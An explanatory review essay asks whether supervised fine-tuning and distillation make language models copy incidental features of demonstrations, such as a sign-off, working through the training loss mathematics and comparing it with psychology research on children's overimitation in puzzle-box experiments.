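# Do fine-tuned models copy the incidental features of demonstrations they treat as authoritative?

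## What counts as an incidental feature, and what fine-tuning does with it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that a language model receives after its first, general training. Developers collect example responses and adjust the model to predict their exact text. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a thousand answers that one customer-support employee wrote. All of them are correct, and all end in "Cheers" because that is how the employee signs off. The company wants a model that answers customers correctly, but the model will almost certainly learn to write "Cheers" as well.

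Each question with its answer is a demonstration, an example of how to reach a goal. The sign-off, "Cheers", is an incidental feature of the demonstration because the goal doesn't require it. The customer would still know how to get a refund without it. Whether a feature is incidental depends on the goal, so we can't tell from the text alone. If the company had wanted replies in this employee's voice, "Cheers" would be part of the job, and a model that dropped it would have failed. Incidental features can also do harm. In a less careful set of answers, they might include an unnecessary request for the order number or a wrong delivery time that the employee repeats from memory.

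Psychologists who study imitation in children distinguish two ways of handling such a feature, emulation and overimitation. Emulation means reaching the demonstrated goal without copying the demonstrator's exact means. Overimitation means copying actions that the observer could see are unnecessary for the goal. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) use both terms in their work with puzzle boxes, *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*.

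### What the training loss measures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After general training alone, that is all it does. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of asking such a model for the capital of France and getting back more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in lists. SFT turns this predictor into something that answers, by raising the probability of whatever the demonstrator wrote. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is for one demonstration

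$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the demonstrated answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and the logarithm is natural. A token that the model already expects adds almost nothing to the sum, and a surprising one adds a lot. Trainers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, write this as a mask of zeros and ones over the tokens. So the customer's question influences the predictions, but the model gets no training in writing customers' questions.

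The formula has no term for the company's goal, so it doesn't measure whether the customer got the refund or whether the instructions work. "Cheers" and the "five" in "within five working days" are both tokens to predict.

Suppose that "Cheers" is a single token, and that before fine-tuning the model gives it a probability of 0.01 at the end of a support answer and gives the more usual "Regards" 0.6. If the demonstration uses "Cheers", that token adds $-\log 0.01$, about 4.6, to the loss. Training then changes the model in the direction that lowers the loss. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, give the slope of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit as $p - 1$, where $p$ is that token's probability.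 Here the slope is −0.99, so raising the logit lowers the loss, and the upward push is close to its maximum of 1. Training pushes each competing token's logit down with a strength equal to that token's probability, which is 0.6 for "Regards".

If the model also gives "five" a probability of 0.01, perhaps because most companies take ten days over a refund, its figures are the same as those for "Cheers", 4.6 and 0.99. But "five" is a fact the customer needs, while "Cheers" is only a habit. Li and colleagues note more generally that a single demonstration mixes essential reasoning with interchangeable word choices, formatting, stylistic preferences and the occasional error, and that SFT corrects hardest wherever the model assigned the text a low probability. Suppose instead that the model gives each of the answer's 60 other tokens a probability of 0.9. Together they contribute about 6.3 to the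 loss and "Cheers" contributes 4.6, so roughly two fifths of the loss on this answer comes from the sign-off.

If we add the line "End your reply with Cheers." to the training prompt, the model follows instructions well enough to give "Cheers" a probability of 0.9 before any fine-tuning. The loss on that token falls to about 0.11, and the push on its logit falls to 0.10, roughly a tenth of what it was, even though the answer is unchanged. Inoculation prompting uses this effect. Developers ask for an unwanted trait in the training prompt so that the model learns less of a tendency to show it when not asked.

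These figures describe one token at one moment of training. The push shrinks as the model learns, and is 0.5 when the probability of "Cheers" reaches 0.5. But all thousand answers end in "Cheers", so no example pushes the other way, and the probability keeps climbing towards 1. If only 700 had ended in "Cheers", the average push would have fallen to zero at a probability of 0.7.

More importantly, the loss covers only the prompts in the training set. A model that writes "Cheers" only to customers and one that writes it under everything, even condolence letters, can have exactly the same loss on these thousand answers. We hardly need an experiment to show that a fine-tuned model picks up the sign-off for support questions, since that follows from the formula, but the formula doesn't determine where else the model will use it.

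### When the demonstrator is another model

The company could also replace the employee with a larger model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe both forms in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*. In distillation on text, the teacher writes answers and the student is trained on them with ordinary SFT, using the loss above. According to *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), this form is very common, partly because it doesn't require access to the teacher's logits.

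In distillation on output probabilities, the student is trained to match the teacher's whole distribution at every position. Fang and colleagues give the example of a picture whose ordinary label is just "cat". A teacher might give 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, which also shows that this cat looks rather like a fox. Similarly, a teacher might end the support answers with probabilities of 0.7 for "Cheers", 0.2 for "Regards" and 0.1 for "Thanks". Training on text gives the student only one of these sign-offs per answer, while training on probabilities gives it all three, with their weights, every time.

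The slope formula extends to this case. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives it as $p_k - Q_k$ for any token $k$, where $Q_k$ is the probability that training aims for. If the student gives "Cheers" a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the upward push is 0.69, and it stops once the student reaches 0.7. So this kind of distillation passes on a habit's strength as well as the habit itself, and it needs very few examples. The part of the loss that matches the teacher still has no term for the goal. Fang and colleagues warn of this problem with teacher-written reasoning, which can be wordy or idiosyncratic, so imitating it exactly puts too much weight on surface form.

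### Can training tell the habit from the answer?

Some training methods do include something like the goal. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them, and the checker can ignore the sign-off. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect of this difference in a small mathematical model. Each response is a single token, and several tokens mean the same thing, much as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all right answers to 2+2. The paper splits the model's parameters into a part for meaning and a part for preferences among equivalent wordings. On any prompt, SFT and the reward push the meaning part in the same direction.

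SFT and the reward differ in the wording part. Starting from a model with no preference, the average SFT push on a wording is proportional to $\rho - 1/M$, where $M$ is the number of equivalent wordings and $\rho$ is how often the teacher picks this one. If there are four wordings and the teacher always picks the same one, this difference is 0.75 for that wording and −0.25 for each of the others. With the reward, the wording part stays at exactly zero. Liang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, fitting the teacher's wording alone causes wrong answers on an earlier task, even though every demonstration was correct.

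That result depends heavily on the starting point, and real models start with many preferences about wording. A reward that ignores sign-offs gives a model no reason to acquire one, but it doesn't remove one the model already uses. In the same equations, the reward's push on a correct wording is proportional to the wording's current probability, so a model that already leaned towards "Cheers" would lean further for as long as it still made mistakes.

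Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried a method that infers a reward from the demonstrations. The method still aims to match the expert's distribution of actions, even though inferring a reward seems similar to inferring the expert's goal, which is roughly what emulation requires. If the expert always writes "Cheers", each demonstration is therefore evidence that "Cheers" is worth writing. The paper reports task performance as good as ordinary SFT or better, with more varied output, but neither result shows whether the method would drop a sign-off.

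One could instead sort the tokens by hand or by machine. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a response into capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and style tokens that don't matter to the task, such as "wait" and "but". The SFT loss is the sum of the losses on the two groups. To separate them, Huang and colleagues had the teacher write the capability tokens and the student write the style tokens, then trained the student on the mixture. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the student was Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B. The student scored 18.75 on the coding benchmark OJBench before training, 8.73 after training on pure teacher text, and 25.43 after training on the mixture.

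Huang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the mismatch in style, but their comparison runs suggest that it has other causes too. When the student wrote all of the text itself, with the teacher's answer as a guide, its score still fell to 14.22.

Gu and colleagues offer a measure that requires no sorting. They use a frozen copy of the model to compute each demonstrated token's probability twice, once given the task and the earlier part of the answer, and once given only the earlier part. The score is the fraction by which including the task reduces the token's surprise (its negative log probability), limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose "refund" has a probability of 0.02 without the customer's question and 0.6 with it. Its surprise falls from 3.9 to 0.5, for a score of about 0.87. "Cheers" has a probability of 0.01 either way and scores 0. In their training method, a token that scores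 0 produces no update, so the model would never learn the sign-off from these answers. Their method did better on mathematics and coding benchmarks than standard SFT, which has no such weighting.

This is probably the closest thing to a working definition of "incidental" that a trainer could compute, but it measures how specific a feature is to the task. A goal can also require things that are the same every time. Suppose the company wants every reply to include the sentence "We will never ask for your password." The customer's question doesn't help predict it, so the sentence's tokens would score close to 0, like "Cheers", although the company needs them. A mistake that depends on the question, such as the wrong delivery time for one country, could score high.

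### Two senses of "authoritative"

It is tempting to say that a fine-tuned model treats its demonstrations as authoritative. That can mean two quite different things.

Authority is built into fine-tuning because the loss counts every target token as correct, whatever its source. Xie and colleagues make this explicit by adding a trust setting, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. The target puts weight $\gamma$ on the demonstrated token and spreads the rest over plausible alternatives. Standard SFT sets $\gamma = 1$ for every token, so a trainee's guess gets the same full trust as an answer from the company's best agent.

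Several newer methods lower the trust, often by setting it to the probability that the model already gives the token. For "Cheers" at 0.01, the push then drops from 0.99 to about 0.01, but it also shrinks for "five", which the company wants the model to learn. Li and colleagues point out that an unlikely token may be noise or new information, and that its probability alone isn't enough to tell which. Developers can also filter or weight the examples by quality, but then they, not the model, judge the source.

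The other sense is stated authority, meaning that the text or the prompt identifies the source as an expert. A natural place for this is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets above the user's messages. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes such instructions as having higher priority than a user's request and as lasting across conversations. A very simple one is "You are a helpful assistant." For training, the company could write, "These replies come from our most experienced agent, who trains the rest of the team." It could also write that they come from a trainee on their first day.

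Both sentences are part of the prompt, $x$, and leave the targets and the trust setting unchanged. They can affect learning only by changing what the model predicts and what it learns to associate with such prompts. The direct effect on the push could be very small. If the model gave "Cheers" a probability of 0.01 when the prompt described the expert and 0.03 when it described the trainee, the pushes would be 0.99 and 0.97. A larger effect would have to come through association, for instance if the model learned to use the sign-off mostly when the prompt described the expert. The formula allows this but doesn't predict it.

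Stated authority is the closer counterpart to a teacher's standing with a child. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, conclude from existing studies that children's overimitation depends on their relationship to the demonstrator and on what they assume about that person. Some studies find more copying of familiar people and others find more copying of strangers or non-human demonstrators, so the direction of the effect is less clear. Either way, the child has some control over how much to copy. Built-in authority has no real equivalent in those experiments. To reproduce it, an experimenter would have to correct the child for every movement that departed from the demonstration, equally firmly for useful and useless movements, and regardless of who the demonstrator was.

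## Why children copy steps they can see are unnecessary

In a typical overimitation experiment, an adult gets a reward out of a puzzle box using some actions that help and some that don't, and then a child has a turn. This line of research started with *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), which compared how children and chimpanzees handled the same box.

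The box had two holes, one in the top behind a bolt and one in the front behind a small door. The reward lay at the bottom of a tube that ran from the front hole, and a barrier inside the box separated the tube from the top hole. The demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the top hole, none of which helped to reach the reward. The demonstrator then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward.

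The box came in two versions, one opaque and one clear. The clear walls let an observer see the rod hit the barrier. Each participant watched three demonstrations and took a turn, then took two more turns, each after one more demonstration. The participant repeated this procedure with the other box.

The twelve chimpanzees, aged two to six, lived at a sanctuary in Uganda. Horner and Whiten measured the share of each animal's rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. Among chimpanzees that began with the opaque box, the median was 59%, and it fell to 6% when they moved to the clear one. Those that began with the clear box had a median of 0% with it and only 8% with the opaque box afterwards. They seem to have remembered what they had seen inside the clear box.

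The sixteen children were three and four years old. Those who began with the opaque box had a median of 71%, and then 80% with the clear box. The others had 75% with the clear box and 80% with the opaque one. Neither change was statistically significant, so seeing the barrier did not detectably reduce the copying. The experimenter had tried to discourage copying. Children in a pilot study had told her they thought the game was about copying her, so in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and then left the room for the child's turn.

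Only the clear box tests overimitation in the strict sense. The two boxes differ in causal opacity, the degree to which an observer cannot see which actions produce the result. Someone watching the opaque box can't tell whether putting the rod in the top hole releases a catch. Copying that step takes a few seconds, and skipping it might lose the reward. *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, therefore classes copying from an opaque box as learning how an object works. Its definition counts the children's 80% with the clear box as overimitation but excludes the chimpanzees' 59% with the opaque box.

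A three-year-old may not understand the box even when its walls are clear, though. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who has used a remote control might well believe that moving a bolt on the outside affects something inside. Much of the later debate is about whether children who copy the useless step know it is useless.

### The case for false beliefs

Lyons, Young and Keil, who coined the term "overimitation", argued in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007) that children don't know the steps they copy are unnecessary. They first trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot unnecessary actions. The experimenter took a toy dinosaur out of familiar containers, for instance by tapping a plastic jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid. He asked which actions he had needed to do and which were "silly", praised right answers and corrected wrong ones. Immediately afterwards,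 he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again with a useless step. He then left the room, telling the child to get the turtle out however they liked.

The children copied the useless step anyway. Another 62 children had the same training but never saw anyone open the new objects, and few of them touched the useless parts. After a demonstration, the odds of using those parts (children who did, divided by children who didn't) were 147 times as high for one object, 22 times for another and 5 times for the third. Children with perfect scores in training copied as often as the rest, so failing to understand what an unnecessary action is can't explain the copying.

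Lyons and colleagues proposed that children automatically encode an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as causes of the result. This usually helps them learn. A child who sees someone turn a key before a toy car will run can learn that the key matters without understanding the circuit. But when an adult deliberately does something useless, the child acquires a false belief about the object. If overimitation arises this way, asking children to leave out useless steps shouldn't help much, because they believe the steps they copied are necessary.

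In one of several tests, the experimenter told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. He then pretended to be in a hurry and asked the child to check whether an assistant had put the turtles back. Children now had a practical reason to be quick, and nobody was watching. Copying didn't fall significantly for two of the three objects. It did fall for the third, but these children still used the useless part four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. However, Hoehl and colleagues describe a later study by McGuigan and Robertson in which children of similar age mostly switched to the efficient method once the experiment was officially over, so it is uncertain how far the habit outlasts the experiment.

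In another test, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", and firmly told them to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as the children who weren't warned. The warning clearly didn't stop the copying, but the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction because it had so few children, divided between two objects.

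The best evidence that causal beliefs matter comes from an experiment with an object in two halves. An adult performed a useless action on one half, then took a toy turtle out of the other. Some children saw the halves joined by a connector, and others saw them separated by a gap. Even young infants are surprised when one object seems to move another without touching it, so children should find it hard to believe that an action on one half could affect the other across a gap. The odds of copying were about five times as high when the halves were connected. When they were separated, children used the useless part no more than children who had seen no demonstration. If children simply wanted to copy the adult or join in a game, they should have copied the action in both cases.

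Children also showed some concern for efficiency when copying the useless step. One object contained a basket that the adult turned for no reason, sometimes by an awkward handle on top. Of the children who copied the turn after seeing the adult use this handle, 78% used an easier grip, as one would expect if they thought the basket had to turn.

### Evidence that children know better

If false beliefs explained everything, overimitation should mostly disappear with objects that children already understand. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight on five tasks with such objects. In one, a demonstrator unclipped a plastic box, tapped the lid twice with a finger, lifted the lid and took out a toy duck. The box had no hidden mechanism, and the experimenter asked the child to get the duck out as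 quickly as possible.

Even so, 62% of the children copied at least one of the five useless actions. On average they copied 2.9 of the five after watching a live demonstrator and 1.2 after watching a video. Copying rose with age, but only among children who saw the live demonstrator. Afterwards the children rated each action on a five-point scale from sensible (a smartly dressed man) to silly (a clown). Relative to a necessary action, children who had copied a useless action rated it as sillier than children who had left it out did.

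The difference in ratings was only just significant. The children also gave their ratings after copying, so perhaps tapping a lid for no reason made them notice how silly it was. But children who copied the tap because it seemed necessary should have rated it as more sensible, and the children who copied rated it as less sensible.

The rise with age is harder to interpret. McGuigan and Whiten (2009), in *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning*, found that children of 23 and 30 months mostly emulated, with both opaque and transparent boxes, whereas children of three and five in their earlier studies had copied everything. An increase with age seems to count against theories that attribute overimitation to immature reasoning. Lyons and colleagues did predict an early rise, because they thought children come to rely more on other people for causal information, but a rise between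 five and eight on objects as simple as a lidded box is harder for their theory to explain. Marsh and colleagues suggest that causal confusion matters more before five and social motives matter more later.

Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds, before their turn, whether they would perform the useless action and why. Marsh and colleagues report that only 10% of the children included in the analysis gave a causal reason, and the other 90% couldn't justify the action. The children had no such trouble explaining the necessary action. They may have held a causal belief about the useless action that they couldn't put into words. But such a belief can't explain the results of other experiments reviewed by Hoehl and colleagues, in which children often copied a useless action even though the demonstrator had performed it after reaching the goal, too late to help achieve it.

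### Affiliation and norms

One of the two main social explanations is the affiliation account, which holds that children copy to be like the demonstrator or to share an activity with them. An experiment by Nielsen and Blank, which Hoehl and colleagues describe, fits this account well. Children watched two adults open a container, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed over the container. Children performed the useless actions only when the adult who had used them stayed. In both cases they had seen the efficient method, so they had every reason to know it worked.

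According to the normative account, children take the demonstration as showing how one ought to do the task. They treat the useless step as essential to a larger activity by convention, even though it has no causal role (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2015). Similarly, someone who kneels during a ceremony needn't think that kneeling has a mechanical effect. The main evidence comes from puppet experiments, including those in *Why do children overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013). After an adult's demonstration, a puppet takes a turn and leaves out the useless step. Children often protest, even when the puppet gets the reward. Wanting to be like the adult wouldn't obviously lead a child to correct a puppet, and neither would believing that the step is needed, once the puppet has succeeded without it.

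However, these experiments may have encouraged children to adopt the interpretation being tested. In one by Kenward, a warm-up taught children to watch what an adult did, do the same and help correct a puppet's mistakes. The results show that children can readily treat a useless step as a rule, but not that they do so whenever they overimitate.

Neither social account easily explains why children copied less when the object was in two halves. Children who copy to please an adult or follow a rule could do so just as well across a gap. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the gap matters when social pressure is low. The children in that experiment took their turn alone. In other studies, where the experimenter stayed in the room, children copied actions with no physical connection to the reward. So doubts about whether a step could work seem to reduce copying, and social pressure can override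 those doubts.

### Copying from a stranger at the zoo

Another explanation treats overimitation as a sensible rule of thumb. People who "copy all, refine later" first reproduce an entire unfamiliar procedure, then drop the unnecessary parts as they gain experience. This makes sense even when they're unsure that each step matters, because most of what people do on purpose has some point and an extra step usually takes little effort. This account resembles that of Lyons and colleagues in holding that people copy for information, but it allows for more doubt and flexibility.

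Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tried to remove the social pressures altogether. They put a transparent puzzle box, similar in design to Horner and Whiten's, among the interactive exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, an experimenter posing as another visitor opened the box using both the necessary and the useless steps, laughed at the note she found inside and moved on. The real visitor didn't know this was an experiment.

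Of 100 visitors who saw this, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Of 121 who opened the box without having seen anyone else do it, 18 performed at least one. Adults, older children and younger children did not differ significantly. The bolt could be pushed or dragged out, and 78 of the 84 who copied used the technique they had seen.

The groups weren't random, because visitors who reached the box before the demonstration could begin went into the comparison group. The two experimenters also noted each visitor's actions from memory, knowing what that person had seen. But it's hard to believe either problem could produce a gap of 84% against 15%. The study is good evidence that overimitation doesn't depend on a laboratory, a teacher or an adult waiting for the child to perform, and that people don't grow out of it.

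The study is less decisive about why visitors copied the useless steps. Whiten and colleagues favour an informational explanation, because seeing one stranger use the box once gave visitors little reason to think the steps were a custom. Visitors might still have assumed that this was the way to use the exhibit, and the researchers didn't ask them. The 16 people who left out every useless step are also evidence against a fully automatic process.

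"Refine later" is easier to check because it implies that useless steps should drop out with practice. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* (2022), children and adults opened a puzzle box three times. On average they performed 46% of the demonstrator's unnecessary actions on the first attempt, 40% on the second and 38% on the third, though the last drop wasn't significant. So most of the initial copying persisted. Horner and Whiten's children copied no less with the second box than with the first.

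### Combining the explanations

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism accounts for the results. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested one way that mechanisms might combine. In their study, 89 preschool children watched a scene in which one person did something wrong and another helped. One of the two then demonstrated a task with unnecessary actions. At first, the children copied the wrongdoer as much as the helper, although they should have copied the wrongdoer less if children overimitate mainly to bond with the demonstrator. They preferred the helper's way only after learning that there was more than one way to do the task. This suggests that children first copy deliberate actions quickly and by default, without asking what each is for, and then copy more selectively, depending on whose method it is.

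Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) argue in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* that people understand an action as serving goals at several levels at once. Tapping the lid doesn't help get the duck out, but it is part of getting the duck out the way the adult showed. A child who has adopted that wider goal is acting rationally. On this view, the experimenter and the child may disagree about what the task is, and the tap is incidental only to the experimenter's version. But almost any copying can look rational if we choose the goal afterwards, so the account needs independent evidence of what the child was trying to do, such as the protests at the puppet.

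### What raises and lowers copying

Some features of the task change how much children copy, even when the demonstrator stays the same. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, asked 131 French and German children aged nine and ten to get a sticker out of a bottle. The solution was to bend a pipe-cleaner into a hook. Each child first had a minute to try alone, and 69% succeeded. The children then watched a video of an adult who performed one useless action before making the hook. In some videos the adult made a loop at the other end of the same pipe-cleaner, and in others the adult laid a piece of string around the bottom of the bottle.

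According to the paper's statistical model, children had a 74% chance of copying the useless action when it involved the same tool as the useful one, and a 50% chance when it involved a different tool. Frick and colleagues suggest that children extend the pipe-cleaner's usefulness to everything the adult does with it. But the useless actions also differed. As they acknowledge, a loop at the end of a hook looks rather like a handle, so children could reasonably have thought it would help, whereas string around a bottle looks like decoration. Isolating the effect of the tool would require using the same useless action in both cases.

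Children who had failed on their own were also more likely to copy (73%) than those who had succeeded (51%). That makes sense if people copy to get information, because a child who already knows that a hook works has less to learn from the adult. Whether the adult smiled after the demonstration made no significant difference.

Unfamiliarity has a similar but smaller effect. In *Are you watching me?* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2018), 86 children aged four to eleven opened simple transparent boxes, some of which had extra buttons, switches or decorations that did nothing. The children copied an average of 1.31 out of two useless actions on the decorated boxes and 1.13 on the plain ones. They were also slightly worse at telling necessary from unnecessary actions on the decorated boxes. This supports the idea that uncertainty promotes copying, even when the uncertainty has no real basis.

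The same experiment varied what the adult did during the child's turn. Children copied an average of 2.77 out of four useless actions both when she watched them and when she left the room, but only 1.83 when she stayed and turned her back. Perhaps children who were alone assumed that she could still see them, or perhaps they took her turned back as a lack of interest and were less keen to join in. The result complicates many earlier experiments, including those of Lyons and colleagues, which left children alone to remove social pressure, because leaving them alone may not remove it.

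Hoehl and colleagues list many other design choices that can affect the results, such as the number of demonstrations, the wording of the instructions and whether the demonstration is live. They also warn that a playful setting may produce more copying than ordinary life, since children may think the game has rules and may have little reason to be efficient. The reported rates also depend on how copying is scored. The 62% in the 2014 study by Marsh and colleagues is the share of children who copied at least once in five tasks, while the 84% at the zoo is the share who copied at least part of one sequence on a single occasion. So overimitation is well established across many tasks and several cultures, but there is no general rate at which children do it.

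## How teacher framing and repeated evidence change what children copy

In most overimitation experiments, the adult performs the useless step every time and seems to know how the box works. In ordinary life, people's actions and knowledge vary more. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a child learning how people open a door. People usually turn the knob, but they also put down groceries, fumble in a purse or slide a bolt. A child who watches enough people can work out that the groceries don't matter, because the door also opens for people who aren't carrying any. The child may also trust someone who lives in the house more than a visitor who is guessing.

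*Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) used the same toys to test both teacher framing and repeated evidence.

### Learning from repeated demonstrations

The first experiment had 81 children, mostly aged three to five. An experimenter showed each child an unfamiliar toy, either a rubbery blue ball or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. She said it played music, but she hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking on the toy, stretching it and rolling it, and did each one twice. The researchers controlled the music remotely, so they could decide which sequences seemed to work.

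If we use a letter for each action, the three groups of 27 children saw these patterns:

- ABC pattern: the experimenter performed ABC on three of her five tries, and it always produced music. DEC and EDC didn't.
- BC pattern: ABC, DBC and EBC produced music. ADC and AEC didn't.
- C pattern: the experimenter performed the same five sequences as in the BC pattern, and all of them produced music.

In the ABC pattern, A always comes before BC, so a child can't tell whether A matters. In the BC pattern, the first action changes and the music still plays, which suggests BC is enough. But the experimenter never performed BC alone, so the toy might need some action before it.

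Each child then had a turn, and the researchers scored what the child did up to the first C. The last row of the table comes from the second experiment, described below.

| Demonstrator and pattern | Full sequence that had worked | BC only | C only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the toy, ABC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Doesn't know the toy, BC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Doesn't know the toy, C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
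| Teacher, BC | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

After the ABC pattern, 20 children copied the full sequence and one shortened it to BC. After the BC pattern, 10 copied a full sequence and seven shortened it, although they had never seen anyone start with B. If children automatically treated every deliberate action as a cause, as Lyons and colleagues proposed, they should have copied full sequences in both groups. The C pattern helps rule out confusion from seeing so many different sequences. Children in the C group saw exactly the same actions as the BC group, but eight performed C by itself and none performed BC.

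Copying A here isn't overimitation in the strict sense because, as with Horner and Whiten's opaque box, the children couldn't see whether A was necessary. Buchsbaum and colleagues still describe it as a kind of overimitation.

### How a teacher changes the inference

Buchsbaum and colleagues compared the children with a Bayesian model, which revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Its general form is

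$$p(h \mid a, e) \propto p(e \mid h, a)\; p(a \mid h)\; p(h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about which sequences make the toy play, $a$ is the sequence that the demonstrator performed, and $e$ is what happened, music or silence. The sign $\propto$ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1 across all hypotheses. The three terms on the right are:

- $p(h)$, how likely the hypothesis seemed before the demonstration
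- $p(e \mid h, a)$, which is 1 if the hypothesis fits what happened and 0 if it doesn't
- $p(a \mid h)$, how likely the demonstrator was to choose this sequence if the hypothesis is true.

The researchers chose the starting probabilities that best fitted the first experiment. These give a sequence of three actions about a 31% chance of being a cause before any evidence, a sequence of two 10% and a single action 3%. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that children expect adults not to waste effort, so they tend to copy more of what an adult did. After the ABC pattern, the formulas give a full sequence a probability of about 78%. Among the children who performed either a full sequence or BC, 95% performed the full sequence. After the BC pattern, the calculated probability was about 51% and the actual share was 59%.

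The term $p(a \mid h)$ plays no part in those figures. A demonstrator who doesn't know how the toy works is equally likely to try a given sequence whichever hypothesis is true, so her choice is no evidence about the toy. A helpful teacher chooses differently. The model assumes that

$$p_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid h) \propto p_{\text{learner}}(h \mid a, e)$$

which means that she favours sequences that would lead a learner to the true hypothesis.

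As a simplified example, suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy needs all of ABC or that BC is enough. The demonstrator, who can perform either ABC or BC, performs ABC and the toy plays, as it would in either case. If she was guessing, she had an even chance of trying ABC whichever hypothesis is true, so the child should stay at 50%.

Now suppose that she is a teacher who shows only sequences that work. If the toy needs all three actions, she has to perform ABC. If BC is enough, she can perform either sequence, but BC would show the learner that A is unnecessary, while ABC would leave the two hypotheses at 50% each. According to the formula, she would then choose BC two thirds of the time and ABC one third. ABC is therefore three times as likely if the toy needs all three actions, so the child should now give that hypothesis a probability of 75%. Although A looks superfluous,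 a good teacher would probably have left it out if the toy worked without it.

In *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020) add a demonstrator who knows how to get the result but isn't trying to teach anyone. She picks at random among the sequences that work. If BC were enough, she would perform ABC only half the time, so seeing ABC would raise the child's probability to 67%. In this example, most of the increase comes from the demonstrator's knowledge rather than from an intent to teach.

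The second experiment tested the prediction about teachers. Another 27 children saw the BC pattern, but this time the experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how it works," and acted as though she had expected each result. This made it a pedagogical demonstration, one presented as deliberate teaching by someone who knows how the thing works. Fourteen children copied a full sequence, and none shortened it to BC. The teaching seems to have made children less willing to drop a step that the evidence suggested was unnecessary.

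The numbers behind this effect are small. The rise from 10 full sequences to 14 could easily be due to chance, while the fall from seven shortened sequences to none is stronger evidence. The two groups also came from separate experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign children to the teacher or the uncertain adult.

Of the 27 children with the teacher, 13 did something else. Across the first experiment, such responses included untried combinations, sequences that had failed, and inventions like throwing the ball. Buchsbaum and colleagues think much of this was exploration, but for the BC pattern their model gives all of it a probability of zero. They report a correlation of 0.99 between the model and the children in the second experiment. This is less impressive than it sounds because there were only a few types of response to compare, although they kept the model's settings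 from the first experiment. Each child also gave only one response, so we can't tell whether individual children weigh probabilities or whether that pattern appears only when their responses are combined.

### When the situation explains an odd action

We also learn less from a demonstrator's choice when she had no alternative. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, studied this with 27 infants and a lamp that lit up when touched. A woman said she was cold, put a blanket around her shoulders and lit the lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while holding the blanket closed with both hands. The infants had a turn with the lamp a week later.

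*Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, reports that in the version published in 2002, 69% of the infants copied the head touch when the woman's hands had been free, and 21% did when her hands had been occupied. All of the infants also used their hands. Most of those who copied the head touch had already lit the lamp by hand, so they didn't need the head touch to light it.

Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation. They suggested that infants who saw that the woman's hands were free inferred that she must have a good reason to use her head. This is an example of explaining away, in which knowing one cause of something gives us less reason to suspect another. If the woman is holding a blanket, that explains why she used her head, so an infant needn't suppose that the lamp works better that way.

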